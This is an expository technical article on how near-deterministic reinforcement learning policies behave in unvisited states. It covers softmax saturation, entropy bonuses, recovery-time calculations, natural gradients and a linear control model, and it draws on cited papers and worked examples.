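# How near-deterministic reinforcement learning policies behave in states they were not trained on

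## Policies, action entropy and unseen states

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error, using a numerical reward to measure success. Training produces a policy, which is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Policies often finish training near-deterministic, meaning that in any given state they trained on, they pick the same action almost every time. Such a policy tends to gather its experience from a narrow set of states. It eventually reaches a state it was not trained on, for example in a new building, in a new game level or after an unlucky bounce.

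Three claims about near-deterministic policies are easy to confuse. The first is that low randomness slows further learning. The second is that a policy's initial parameters determine what it does in states it never visited. The third is that low randomness makes a policy brittle. Each claim needs different evidence, and distinguishing them requires a few definitions.

### The parts of a decision problem

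The standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018) uses the example of an office robot that collects empty soda cans. The robot's *state* is the information it bases its decisions on, which here is only whether its battery is high or low. Its *actions* are to search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the battery is low, recharge. The *reward* is a number it receives after each action: +1 for every can, and −3 whenever the battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue the robot.

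The robot aims for a large *return*, the sum of rewards from some moment onwards. Each step of delay usually multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, three cans on three successive steps give a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71.

Suppose that at low battery the robot's policy recharges with probability 0.8 and searches with probability 0.2. The *value* of that state, V(s), is the expected return from following the policy from that state onward. The *action value* Q(s,a) is the expected return if the robot takes action a first and then follows the policy. Suppose also that recharging has an action value of 10 and searching has one of 5. The state then has a value of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9. The *advantage* of an action is its action value minus the state's value, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), so recharging has an advantage of +1 and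 searching has one of −4. The average advantage in a state, weighted by the policy's probabilities, is always zero.

A policy for a large problem is usually a neural network, and the network's output has to become a set of probabilities somehow. For a short list of actions the common device is the *softmax*. The network gives each action a score, or *logit*, z, and the probability of action a is

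$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}.$$

With two actions, the probabilities depend only on the gap between the logits. A gap of 0 gives 50/50, and a gap of about 4.6 gives 99/1. No finite gap gives 100/0, which is why the policies in this report are *near*-deterministic.

Policies for continuous actions, such as a steering angle, are usually *Gaussian*. The network outputs a mean and a standard deviation, and the action is a random draw from the bell curve they define. With a mean of 10 degrees and a standard deviation of 2, about 95 per cent of the draws fall between 6 and 14 degrees. If the standard deviation shrinks to 0.1, the car steers at almost exactly 10 degrees every time.

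### Action entropy and why training lowers it

*Action entropy* measures how spread out the action probabilities are in a given state:

$$H(\pi(\cdot|s)) = -\sum_a \pi(a|s)\log \pi(a|s).$$

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are to base 2. A policy that chooses between two actions has an entropy of 1 bit if the probabilities are 50/50, about 0.47 bits at 90/10, about 0.08 bits at 99/1, and 0 if one action is certain. The entropy of a Gaussian policy can also be negative. In the steering example, it is about 3.05 bits at a standard deviation of 2 degrees and about −1.27 bits at 0.1 degrees. Both figures would change if the angle were in radians, so the sign of the entropy has no meaning for continuous actions, although a fall in entropy does.

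Training usually lowers action entropy, partly because an ordinary decision problem, in which the policy has access to the full state, always has a deterministic optimal policy. The value of a state is an average of its action values, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. A policy that always takes a best action therefore does at least as well as any other, though mixing actions that tie for best is also optimal. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* that a softmax policy reaches the deterministic optimum only as its parameters go to infinity, so training can keep widening the gaps between logits for as long as it runs.

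The argument that training naturally ends in low entropy fails when the policy lacks the information it needs to tell states apart. Sutton and Barto give the example of a corridor of three states that look identical to the policy, with a reward of −1 per step. In the middle state, the effects of "left" and "right" are swapped. A policy that goes right 95 per cent of the time needs about 44 steps on average to get out, and one that goes left 95 per cent of the time needs about 82. The same calculation gives about 204 steps for a policy that goes right 99 per cent of the time. The best policy goes right with probability 0.59, which is nearly one bit of entropy, and needs about 11.6 steps.

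### The policy gradient and where its data come from

The second reason is the learning rule. A large family of algorithms adjusts the policy's parameters, θ, by gradient ascent on the expected return. In words: run the policy; for each action it took, find the change in parameters that would make that action more likely in that state; apply the change in proportion to the action's advantage, and in reverse if the advantage is negative. As a formula, in the form that Agarwal and colleagues give,

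$$\nabla_\theta V(s_0) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi}}\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot|s)}\big[A(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a|s)\big].$$

The inner expectation, over actions, is the *learning signal* in state s, which is the expected parameter update from experience in that state. The outer expectation weights each state by $d^{\pi}$, the *state visitation distribution*, which is how often the current policy visits each state, with later visits discounted.

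Training makes actions that lead to more reward than usual more likely and the rest less likely, so a policy typically moves towards one action per state. Its entropy can rise before it falls. If a policy initially strongly favours the worse of two actions, it has to pass through 50/50, where entropy is highest, before it can favour the better one. A low-entropy policy can also be a bad one, because lucky rewards early in training can make it strongly favour the wrong action.

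Because the formula weights states by $d^{\pi}$, algorithms that follow it directly are *on-policy*, meaning that they learn from what the current policy does. A state that the policy does not reach has zero weight in the update. *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification* (Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues, 2020) contrasts these algorithms with value-based methods, which can reuse data from all earlier runs.

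The range of states a policy reaches in practice shrinks quickly as the policy becomes more deterministic. In a maze with ten forks in a row, two branches at each and no way back, a 50/50 policy takes each of the 1,024 routes about once in a thousand episodes. A 99/1 policy takes its most likely route in about 90 per cent of episodes, and takes the route that differs from it at every fork with probability 10⁻²⁰. Softmax probabilities are never zero, so in principle this policy can still go anywhere, but in practice no training run will reach the end of that route.

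How training affects a policy's behaviour in an unvisited state depends on how the program stores the policy. If it keeps a separate logit for every state and action, the logits of an unvisited state keep their initial values. A neural network uses the same weights for all states, so every update in a visited state also changes the output in other states, which can improve or worsen the policy there.

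Agarwal and colleagues show that, for policies that store each action probability as its own parameter, a small gradient guarantees a nearly optimal policy only if training covers the states that an optimal policy would visit. Their bound includes the largest ratio between the optimal policy's visitation frequency and the current policy's. If an optimal policy would spend half its time in a region that makes up a millionth of the current policy's visits, the ratio is at least 500,000 and the guarantee is close to worthless. Training can therefore appear finished, because the gradient is small, even when it has left whole regions unexplored.

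### The entropy bonus, and a different kind of entropy

The usual counterweight is an *entropy bonus*, an extra term in the training objective that rewards action entropy:

$$\text{expected return} \;+\; \beta\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi}}\big[H(\pi(\cdot|s))\big].$$

Sedlmeier and colleagues say the entropy bonus is meant to prevent overconfidence, encourage exploration and discourage premature convergence on a poor solution. The coefficient β sets the bonus's weight. In a one-step problem with two actions whose rewards differ by 1, and entropy computed with natural logarithms, the optimal logit gap is 1/β. The optimal policy picks the better action about 88 per cent of the time at β = 0.5 and 99.995 per cent of the time at β = 0.1, so a policy trained with an entropy bonus can still be near-deterministic.

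This form of the bonus covers only the states the policy visits. A stronger version, *maximum-entropy reinforcement learning*, includes future entropy in the return. It therefore also favours actions that lead to states where the policy can stay random without losing much reward.

Neither version directly rewards *state entropy*, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its visits over states and is computed by applying the same formula to $d^{\pi}$ instead of the action probabilities. Random actions do not always produce wide coverage. A counterexample is a chain of states that Arjovsky (2019) describes in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*. In each state, one of two actions moves the agent one step forward and the other sends it back to the beginning. Suppose the chain has 32 states.

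A policy that flips a fair coin everywhere has the maximum action entropy, 1 bit, but half its visits go to the first state, a quarter to the second, an eighth to the third. Its state entropy is about 2 bits, and it would need on the order of two billion episodes to reach the end. A deterministic policy that always takes the forward action has zero action entropy and visits all 32 states equally, for a state entropy of 5 bits. (Both figures ignore discounting.)

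A near-deterministic policy tends to visit few states, but this is not guaranteed. The tendency is strongest when the start state is fixed, the environment adds little randomness and episodes are short compared with the size of the state space.

### Three ways for a state to be unseen

An *unseen state* is one that contributed no data to training. This can happen in three ways, which call for different remedies.

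The mildest reason a state is unseen is chance. The policy would eventually reach it, but did not happen to during training. More episodes with the same policy will include the state.

Other states can be reached only through actions that the policy no longer takes. Running more episodes hardly helps, as the maze arithmetic shows. The policy has to act differently, through higher action entropy or deliberate exploration. It may have visited some of these states and learned from them early in training, when it was still fairly random, so those states are not strictly unseen. Someone who has only the finished policy cannot tell which ones they are.

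The agent can reach the remaining states only if the environment is changed. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) illustrates them with a grid in which the agent starts from a fixed square and every move takes it one column to the right, either straight or diagonally. No policy can bring it to the upper left corner. That corner is still a sensible place from which to head for the goal, and an experimenter can put the agent there by changing the starting square.

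Witty and colleagues call a state reachable if some policy would encounter it with probability above a small threshold. Reachable states are *on-policy* if the policy under study encounters them that often, and *off-policy* otherwise. Off-policy states therefore include those the policy reaches only by rare accident as well as those on routes it no longer takes. They reserve the word extrapolation for unreachable states. They argue that an agent that stores a separate entry for each state, and has explored every reachable one, could act perfectly in all of them, yet most people would not say that it generalises.

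A "changed environment" can differ from the training environment only in its starting state. Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024), in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, study problems in which a *context*, such as the position of the doorways between four rooms, is fixed at the start of each episode. If the agent's observation includes everything about the context that matters, a new context amounts to a new starting state in one large environment. Training and test contexts can come from the same distribution. The test is then in-distribution in the usual statistical sense, although every state in it may be unreachable from the training contexts. Sedlmeier and colleagues, by contrast, call any state that training did not include "out-of-distribution", so readers need to check how each paper uses the term.

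Weltevrede and colleagues also give a small example of why a confident policy's narrow path could matter even in states that no exploration can reach. An agent starts at the end of one arm of a cross and has to move to the centre. Each of the four training contexts has a different starting arm and background colour, so the colour perfectly predicts the right action along the optimal paths. A policy that reads the agent's position and a policy that reads only the colour would earn the same reward in training, but they act differently on an unseen white background. The training objective is *underdetermined*, meaning that several policies satisfy it equally well but differ in unseen states. If the agent also visits the other arms under each colour, colour no longer predicts the right action, and the colour-reading policy begins to fail during training, where the learning rule can correct it.

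### Acting in an unseen state and learning in it

What a policy does in an unseen state with its parameters frozen is a separate question from how fast it improves if training continues in that state. Weltevrede and colleagues study the first question, which they call zero-shot transfer, and allow no fine-tuning or adaptation period.

A policy can act poorly when it first reaches an unseen state and still learn quickly there, or act well and be slow to change. Suppose an unseen state has two actions, one clearly better than the other. A policy that initially gives each action a 50% probability acts badly about half the time, but it tries the better action often enough to have plenty to learn from. A policy that gives the worse action a 99% probability does badly from the start and tries the better one only about once in a hundred visits. If the policy gives the better action a 99% probability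 instead, it performs almost perfectly, and its slowness to change does no harm, at least until the environment changes again. An experiment that measures only reward on arrival in a new environment cannot distinguish a policy that would recover within minutes from one that would stay stuck.

All of this depends on the action entropy in the unseen state, which low entropy in the training states does not determine. Sedlmeier and colleagues hypothesize that training lowers entropy in the states it covers, and ask whether entropy stays higher in unseen states. It may not always do so, because the network uses the same weights in every state. A network that has learned large logit gaps in its training states may also produce large gaps, and so low entropy, in states where it has no experience. Entropy alone would not identify those states as unseen.

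## Calculation: why a confident policy learns little

The claim that low action entropy slows learning is based on a short calculation. The calculation is exact for a *tabular softmax* policy, which has a separate logit for every action in every state. Much of it also applies to neural networks, which share weights between states but usually end in the same softmax.

### The update to a single logit

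Take one state and ask how the log-probability of action b changes when the logit of action a moves. Differentiating the softmax gives

$$\frac{\partial \log \pi(b|s)}{\partial z_a} = \mathbb{1}[a=b] - \pi(a|s),$$

where the first term is 1 if a and b are the same action and 0 otherwise. The list of these derivatives, one per logit, is called the *score*.

The policy gradient multiplies the score by the advantage of the action taken and averages over the policy's actions. For the logit of action a, the average is π(a|s)A(s,a) minus π(a|s) times the average advantage, which is zero. Weighting by visits then gives

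$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial z_{s,a}} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\; d^{\pi}(s)\;\pi(a|s)\;A(s,a).$$

Agarwal and colleagues derive this formula and note that any nearly deterministic softmax policy has a gradient close to zero. The update is proportional to how often the policy visits the state and how often it takes the action there, and both can be tiny even when the advantage is large.

The soda-can robot example shows how an action's probability affects its learning signal. At low battery, recharging has an action value of 10 and searching has one of 5, with both held fixed. If the robot chooses each action half the time, the state's value is 7.5, recharging has an advantage of 2.5, and the signal to its logit is 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25. If the robot recharges only 1 per cent of the time, the policy is much worse and the advantage of recharging rises to 4.95, but the signal falls to 0.01 × 4.95, or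 about 0.05, which is 25 times weaker.

A robot that recharges 99 per cent of the time also gets a signal of about 0.05, because with two actions the signal is always p(1 − p) times the gap between their values. A small gradient therefore does not show whether a confident policy is right or wrong.

### Rarely visited states

Suppose a state lies behind three forks, and at each fork the policy takes the necessary branch with probability 0.01. The policy reaches the state in 0.01³ of episodes, or one in a million. A training run of 10,000 episodes has about a 1 per cent chance of reaching it at least once. If the branch probability were 0.1, the policy would reach the state once in a thousand episodes, and if it were 0.5, once in eight.

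This factor does not depend on how confident the policy is once it reaches the hidden state. Even a policy that is still split 50/50 between two actions there has almost no chance to improve.

Random policies can miss states too, as in Arjovsky's chain. Agarwal and colleagues bound the gradient in a similar chain of H + 2 states with four actions, where the only reward is at the far end. They assume that the policy takes the forward action less than a quarter of the time in each state, which an almost uniform policy can satisfy. For long enough chains, the gradient is then at most (1/3)^(H/4). With H = 600 that is below 10⁻⁷¹, while the policy's expected return is still at least 75 short of the optimum. (Their result is for policies that store probabilities directly rather than logits, so it comes from the visits and not from the softmax.)

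### Saturated actions

The other factor, the action probability, is called *saturation* when it makes updates small. It has a simple relation to entropy.

If the policy takes action a, the squared length of the score is (1 − π(a))² plus the sum of the other actions' squared probabilities. Averaging over actions gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\text{score}\|^2 = 1-\sum_a \pi(a|s)^2 \;\le\; 1-e^{-H},$$

with the entropy H in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The inequality holds because the sum of squared probabilities is the average of π(a) over the policy's own actions, and the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, which here is −H.

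At 50/50, the mean squared score and the bound are both 0.5. At 99/1, the mean is about 0.02, and the entropy of 0.056 nats gives a looser bound of 0.054. If advantages lie between −1 and 1, the bound also applies to the mean squared size of a single update to the logits. Low entropy therefore keeps updates small on average, but high entropy does not guarantee large ones, because the advantages are zero when a uniform policy chooses among equally good actions.

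Samples contribute very unevenly to this average. At 99/1, the squared score is 0.0002 when the policy takes its usual action and 1.96 when it takes the rare one, so ninety-nine samples in a hundred contribute almost nothing. *Does This Gradient Spark Joy?* (Osband, 2026) tests a way to exploit this unevenness. The method ranks samples by the product of advantage and *surprisal*, the negative log-probability of the action, and computes updates only for the highest-ranked samples. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, keeping 3 per cent of the gradient terms gave faster learning than the standard policy gradient. The ranking fails when a rare action's reward varies a lot, because a lucky draw then looks like a valuable discovery.

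Random noise in the rewards does not help a saturated softmax policy learn either. Garg, Tosatto and colleagues show in *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (2021) that when one action has all the probability, both the expected update and its variance are zero. A real softmax policy never quite reaches that point, but both quantities shrink as it approaches. Their example has three actions with average rewards of 0, 0 and 1, and a policy that always takes the first. The usual estimator multiplies the reward noise by a score of zero, so the policy does not change, however noisy the rewards are.

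They propose an estimator that changes only the logit of the action taken, by the reward minus a baseline. When the baseline equals the policy's average reward, this estimator has the same expected value as the usual one, but the noise no longer cancels, so the logits drift at random until the policy samples a different action. A baseline that is too high helps more systematically. With a baseline of 2 in the example, every action's reward is below the baseline, and the expected updates pull the policy towards probabilities of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. In their experiments, which included deliberately saturated policies and tasks that changed during training, the new estimator matched or beat the usual one.

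### How long recovery takes

Small updates accumulate, so the practical question is how long a confident policy takes to change its mind. Consider one state and two actions whose values differ by 1. The policy takes the better action with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is a single adjustable parameter. Gradient ascent in small steps moves z at the rate p(1 − p). Start at a low p and let L = ln((1 − p)/p), so that z begins at −L and has to reach 0, where p = 0.5. The time required is

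$$\int_{-L}^{0}\frac{dz}{p(1-p)}=\int_{-L}^{0}\left(2+e^{z}+e^{-z}\right)dz = 2L+2\sinh(L).$$

Recovery takes about 13 units of time from p = 0.1, 108 from 0.01 and 1,013 from 0.001. With a step size of 0.1, a unit is ten updates. The sinh term dominates as p gets smaller, so the recovery time is roughly 1/p. With two separate logits instead of one parameter, the gap between them moves twice as fast, so all three times halve.

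The formula is symmetric, so a policy that starts at 50/50 also needs 1,013 units to reach 99.9 per cent on the better action. If the rewards then swap, the policy needs another 1,013 units to get back to 50/50. Garg and colleagues list a changing environment as one way a policy can end up saturated on a bad action, along with pretraining on a slightly different task and unlucky updates.

Learning is much slower when the route has several forks. Suppose the only reward, worth 1, lies behind three forks, and the policy takes the correct branch at each with probability p. The expected return is p³, and each fork's parameter changes at the rate p³(1 − p). Starting from p = 0.01, reaching 0.5 at every fork takes about 340,000 units, compared with 108 for a single fork.

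These figures assume exact gradients. An agent that learns from samples has to wait for the rare actions to occur and will often see no reward for long stretches.

### Can one reward push the logits without limit?

Recovery time depends on how far apart the logits are, so it matters whether anything stops them from separating. Turner and Einhorn argue in *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* that nothing does, and that a policy can receive an unlimited number of updates from a single kind of reward.

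The example has one state and two possible words, "wedding" with a reward of 1 and "party" with a reward of 0.5. The algorithm estimates the state's value as the last reward it received, and adds the advantage to the logit of the chosen word. The estimate starts at 0, so the first "wedding" has an advantage of 1, which raises its probability from 0.5 to 0.73. The estimate is now 1, so "party" has an advantage of -0.5. Its logit falls, and the probability of "wedding" rises to 0.82. The estimate is then 0.5, so the next "wedding" has an advantage of 0.5 and its probability rises to 0.88. The gap between the two words' probabilities keeps growing even though their rewards stay the same.

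The proposed remedy, *action-conditioned TD error*, subtracts a prediction of the reward for the chosen word. TD stands for temporal difference, the gap between successive predictions of return. Each prediction soon becomes accurate, and the updates then become zero. In the example, the two logits rise by totals of 1 and 0.5, and the policy settles at about 62 per cent "wedding".

Commenters on the post objected that the oscillating value estimate comes from its learning rate, and that the real problem is too little exploration. They are right that the oscillation is avoidable, but exact advantages would not cap the logits either. Saturation slows the growth of confidence as well as recovery, so the gap between logits grows roughly as the logarithm of training time. In the recovery-time calculation, it reaches about 14 after a million units of training.

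Another commenter pointed out that near-certainty is desirable when one option really is better, as in a choice between ice cream and a slap in the face. Turner and Einhorn's rule gives up the optimal policy by design, so this is a real drawback. Turner replied that training an AI to reason correctly does not require reinforcing a line of reasoning indefinitely.

Their experiment gives limited support. A small transformer (a neural network used in language models) played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. When trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, it quickly settled on alternating between cooperation and defection, the best strategy available. When trained with the new rule, it did not settle on one strategy, but its behaviour varied across ten trials and drifted slowly, perhaps towards choosing at random. An attempt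 to compare the two rules on text adventure games failed because the models could not learn to play.

### More than two actions

With two actions and exact gradients, the better action's probability always rises, however slowly. A third action can make it fall.

Suppose a policy chooses among three actions with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and their probabilities are 0.01, 0.94 and 0.05. The occasional bad action lowers the average reward to 0.861, so the second-best action has a positive advantage of 0.039, while the best action has an advantage of 0.139. Multiplying each advantage by the action's probability gives the gradient for its logit, which is 0.037 for the second-best action and 0.0014 for the best. The second-best action's logit therefore grows about 26 times as fast, and the best action becomes even less likely.

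Mei and Osband (2026) call this self-trapping in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*. With the same three rewards, they started a policy with action probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94, which strongly favoured the worst action. The standard gradient first moved the policy towards the second-best action, then took more than 7,000 iterations to move it away from that action.

In an earlier paper, *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax*, Mei, Xiao and colleagues prove a lower bound on such delays. For any step size up to 1, there are starting points from which the exact softmax gradient takes at least C/(Δp) steps to escape a bad action. Here Δ is the reward gap between the best and second-best actions, p is the best action's initial probability, and C is a positive constant. The bound scales as 1/p, as in the two-action calculation. They also measured escape times in a problem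 where all the inferior actions give the same reward, and found that the time was inversely proportional to p when p was small.

In another of their experiments, 20 randomly initialised policies trained for 30,000 steps on a problem with six actions and random rewards. Some quickly reached a 99 per cent probability of choosing the best action, while others stayed close to always choosing a worse one and would have needed many orders of magnitude more steps. The gradients were exact, so sampling error cannot explain the difference. Simple fixes such as a larger step size or a normalised gradient did not work well.

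These results are compatible with the proof by Agarwal and colleagues that softmax gradient ascent eventually finds an optimal policy from any initial logits. Their theorem doesn't bound how long this takes, and they conjecture that convergence can be exponentially slow. The theorem also assumes that episodes can start in every state. They leave open whether it holds without that assumption, because visiting a state rarely effectively lowers the learning rate there.

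### Why an entropy bonus may come too late

An entropy bonus, which is meant to keep a policy away from saturation, has a gradient that contains the same small factor, p(1 − p). In the two-action example, the bonus pushes z at the rate β p(1 − p) ln((1 − p)/p). At p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, that is about 0.0045, less than half the push of 0.0099 from the reward. A bonus of this size can slow the approach to saturation, but it adds little once the policy is saturated.

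Agarwal and colleagues use a stronger penalty, a *log barrier*, which grows without limit as any action's probability approaches zero. At the same p and with a coefficient of 0.1, its push on z is 0.049, about eleven times that of the entropy bonus. It also applies equally in every state, whether or not the policy visits it. They prove that with this penalty the number of steps needed grows only polynomially with the number of states and actions, provided the starting states cover the ones that matter. They could not prove this for the ordinary entropy bonus.

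Mei and Osband keep the objective and change the update. Their rule reduces the weight of actions with negative advantages, and reduces it more for rarer actions. Bad actions then stop reinforcing the second-best one, which removes the trap. For the limiting version of the rule, which ignores negative advantages, they prove an escape bound that is logarithmic in the initial ratio of the favoured action's probability to the best action's.

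However, that bound also divides by the total probability of all the actions the policy does not favour, so a policy that gives its favoured action a probability of 99.9 per cent can still take about ten times as long to escape as one that gives it 99 per cent. With only two actions, there is no trap to remove, and recovery still takes time proportional to 1/p. They also construct a counterexample in which the rule gets stuck when states share parameters, although it recovered faster than the standard gradient in their test with a neural network on MNIST.

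### Policies that do not saturate

Saturation comes from using the softmax with the ordinary gradient, not from low entropy in general. Gaussian policies are the clearest counterexample.

For a Gaussian policy with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the score with respect to the mean is (a − μ)/σ², and its average square is 1/σ². In the steering example, this is 0.25 at a standard deviation of 2 degrees and 100 at 0.1 degrees. Although the score grows as the policy becomes more deterministic, the expected update to the mean does not grow without bound, because it equals the average slope of the action value under the bell curve. This average approaches the slope at the mean as σ shrinks.

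A narrow Gaussian policy can keep learning because it tries actions on both sides of its current choice and shifts towards the better side. A near-deterministic softmax policy has to raise the probability of a separate action that it rarely samples. However, the Gaussian's gradient estimates get noisier as σ shrinks. If returns vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1, the resulting error in a single-sample gradient estimate has a standard deviation of 0.5 when σ is 2 degrees and 10 when σ is 0.1 degrees. The policy can still learn, but it needs more data.

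The visitation argument still fully applies. If a car's steering angle has a mean of 10 degrees and a standard deviation of 2, the car turns more than 16 degrees about once in 740 draws. With a standard deviation of 0.1, it never does in practice, so it doesn't reach the roads that such a turn leads to.

A *deterministic policy gradient* takes this to the limit of zero entropy. The policy outputs a single action μ(s), and a second network, the *critic*, estimates action values. The update is

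$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\nabla_\theta \mu_\theta(s)\;\nabla_a Q(s,a)\big|_{a=\mu_\theta(s)}\right].$$

The update finds which way the action should move to increase its estimated value, then changes the parameters to move it that way. It does not use action probabilities. *Deterministic Policy Gradients in the Era of Soft RL* (Sharon, Dey and Zhang, 2026) lists low variance among the method's advantages, because it does not have to sample actions, and inefficient exploration among its drawbacks.

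The method works only for continuous actions, and the critic has to estimate the slope from the training data. If the data contain only the policy's own action in each state, they don't show whether a neighbouring action is better. Practical versions therefore add random noise to the actions during training. Even then, the slope describes only the effect of small changes to the action, so the policy can settle on an inferior peak of the reward, as several standard algorithms did in a one-dimensional demonstration by Sharon and colleagues.

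### Learning rules that remove the small factors

The *natural policy gradient* keeps the softmax but rescales the update according to how strongly each parameter affects the policy's action probabilities. For a tabular policy, Agarwal and colleagues show that this rescaling cancels both small factors, so the update to each logit is proportional to A(s,a).

In the two-action example, z now moves at a constant rate of 1. The probability of the better action rises from p to 0.5 in L units of time, which is 2.2 for p = 0.1, 4.6 for p = 0.01 and 6.9 for p = 0.001. The ordinary gradient took 13, 108 and 1,013 units. Agarwal and colleagues prove a bound on the number of iterations that does not depend on the number of states or on how well the starting states cover the state space. With a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, 2,000 iterations are enough to get within 0.1 of the optimal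 value.

Those results assume that the algorithm knows the advantages exactly. Natural gradients remove the delay in using information, but the agent still has to collect it, and an agent that tries an action once in a thousand visits has little data for estimating that action's advantage. A large step based on a poor estimate can go the wrong way. The results also exclude states that cannot be reached from the starting distribution.

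Mei and colleagues reach a similar update by deleting the probability from the softmax gradient, which produces the known method mirror descent. They also propose replacing the softmax with an *escort transform*, which makes each probability proportional to the absolute value of a parameter raised to some power. If the power is 2, the factor π(a) in the gradient becomes its square root, so an action with probability 0.01 gets a factor of 0.1. If the power is 1, the factor disappears, but the guarantee worsens more quickly as the number of actions grows.

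Data from other policies can remove the visitation limit. If an earlier, more random policy or a human demonstrator reached the state behind the three forks, an *off-policy* algorithm can learn from those records repeatedly. Sharon and colleagues note that deterministic policy gradients can use such data directly, while the stochastic policy gradient needs corrections that add variance. Even with perfect coverage, a saturated softmax policy changes slowly, because the corrected gradient within a state is still π(a|s)A(s,a).

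*Q-learning*, which learns action values and picks the action with the highest estimate, avoids that problem too. *Examining Policy Entropy of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Personalization Tasks* (Dereventsov, Starnes and Webster, 2022) compares its updates with those of a softmax policy gradient. In the first experiment, each agent labels MNIST digits and receives a reward of 1 for a correct label. The agent's actions don't affect which images it sees, so differences in visitation don't affect the comparison.

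The softmax agent learns only when it picks the right label, and the update to that label's output is proportional to 1 minus the label's probability. The Q-learning agent learns from both right and wrong picks, and its update is proportional to the difference between the reward and the reward it predicted. The two agents solved the task in similar time, but for most of training the softmax agent almost never used labels 2, 7 and 8, while the Q-learning agent used a wider range throughout.

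The Q-learning policy always picks the same label for a given image, so its action entropy is zero in every state. It learned anyway, because its learning rule does not depend on its action probabilities. But it still has to try a label to learn that label's value, so low entropy can limit even Q-learning when nothing else makes the agent explore.

### Evidence from the entropy of untrained networks

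If a confident start slows learning, randomly initialised networks that start with low entropy should fail more often. Jang and Kim (2021), in *Entropy-Aware Model Initialization for Effective Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by using PPO to train 30 networks on each of two Atari games, Pong and Breakout. Each network started with different random weights, and those with low initial entropy failed more often. A failure meant ending with about the worst possible score, −21 in Pong or 0 in Breakout.

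Many networks almost always chose the same action before any training. Across 1,000 random initialisations per game, the average entropy was 0.189 nats for Pong, where the maximum for six actions is about 1.79, and 0.247 nats for Breakout, where the maximum for four actions is about 1.39.

Jang and Kim then drew new random weights until the entropy exceeded 0.5, and trained only the networks that passed. Failures fell from 22 to 6 out of 30 in Pong, and from 15 to 1 in Breakout. Finding a network that passed took about five draws on average and less than a minute, compared with training times of roughly 1.7 and 2.9 hours.

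These differences are too large to be due to chance, though they come from only two games and one algorithm. The entropy scale is also uncertain. The paper's printed formula divides by the number of actions, which would cap entropy in Pong at about 0.30 nats, yet the paper reports values up to 0.98. The reported values probably come from the standard formula, and the comparison between the two groups does not depend on which formula was used.

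The experiment does not isolate the cause of the failures. A network with low initial entropy visits few states and has small softmax gradients, and either could be responsible. Selecting networks by entropy may also select for other properties, such as smaller weights or outputs that respond less erratically to the image. A cleaner test would rescale the final logits of the same network and change nothing else.

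## Solvable models: how the starting point decides behaviour in unseen states

In a few simple models, one can calculate exactly how training affects a policy's behaviour in a state it never visits. The simplest is the tabular softmax policy, a lookup table in which training doesn't update the entries for unvisited states. Suppose the soda-can robot starts with a 70 per cent chance of searching at low battery, and its battery never runs low in training. After training, the chance is still 70 per cent, however close to deterministic the robot's policy has become at high battery.

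Only a term that acts on every state can change the policy in unvisited states. Weight decay, a penalty that shrinks all parameters slightly at each update, pulls the logits of unvisited states towards zero and so makes the policy there more uniform. The log barrier of Agarwal and colleagues has the same effect, but the ordinary entropy bonus does not.

When a policy is a lookup table, its starting parameters determine what it does in unseen states. Low action entropy matters only because it affects how many states go unseen during training. Policies that share parameters between states are harder to analyse.

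### A linear controller with many equally good solutions

Razin, Alexander and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control*, study a model that shares parameters and is still simple enough for proofs. The state x is a list of D numbers, such as positions and speeds. The action, which control engineers call the control, is another list of D numbers, u. The state changes according to

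$$x_h = A\,x_{h-1} + B\,u_{h-1}, \qquad u_h = K x_h.$$

The matrix A describes how the state moves on its own, and B describes how the controls affect it. The matrix K is the policy. It gives exactly one control for each state, so its action entropy is zero throughout training.

The goal is to bring the state to zero. Training minimises the sum of the squared lengths of the states over H steps, averaged over a set S of starting states:

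$$J(K)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x_0\in S}\;\sum_{h=0}^{H}\big\|(A+BK)^h x_0\big\|^2 .$$

The objective does not penalise control and $B$ is invertible, so the best controller brings the state to zero in one step by cancelling its uncontrolled motion. A controller $K$ does this on the training starts if $Kx_0=-B^{-1}Ax_0$ for every training start $x_0$.

If the initial states used in training do not span all D directions, infinitely many controllers satisfy this condition. Suppose D = 2, A and B are both the identity matrix, and every episode starts at (1, 0). The state then stays where it is unless the controller moves it. An optimal controller must respond to (1, 0) with (−1, 0), but its response to (0, 1) does not affect the training cost.

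The objective does not determine a unique controller, partly because it does not penalize large controls. Razin and colleagues show that adding such a penalty gives some systems a single optimal controller, although others still have infinitely many.

### Why the gradient cannot change some responses

The gradient of the training cost has the form

$$\nabla J(K)=\sum_{h=0}^{H-1} G_h\;\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x_0\in S} x_h x_h^{\top},$$

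where the matrix $G_h$ collects the effects that a control at step h has on later costs. Multiply this by any state x. Each term then contains the product $x_h^{\top}x$, which is zero if x is perpendicular to the visited state $x_h$. If x is perpendicular to every visited state, the whole product is zero and the update leaves Kx unchanged. In other words, the rows of the gradient lie in the span of the visited states.

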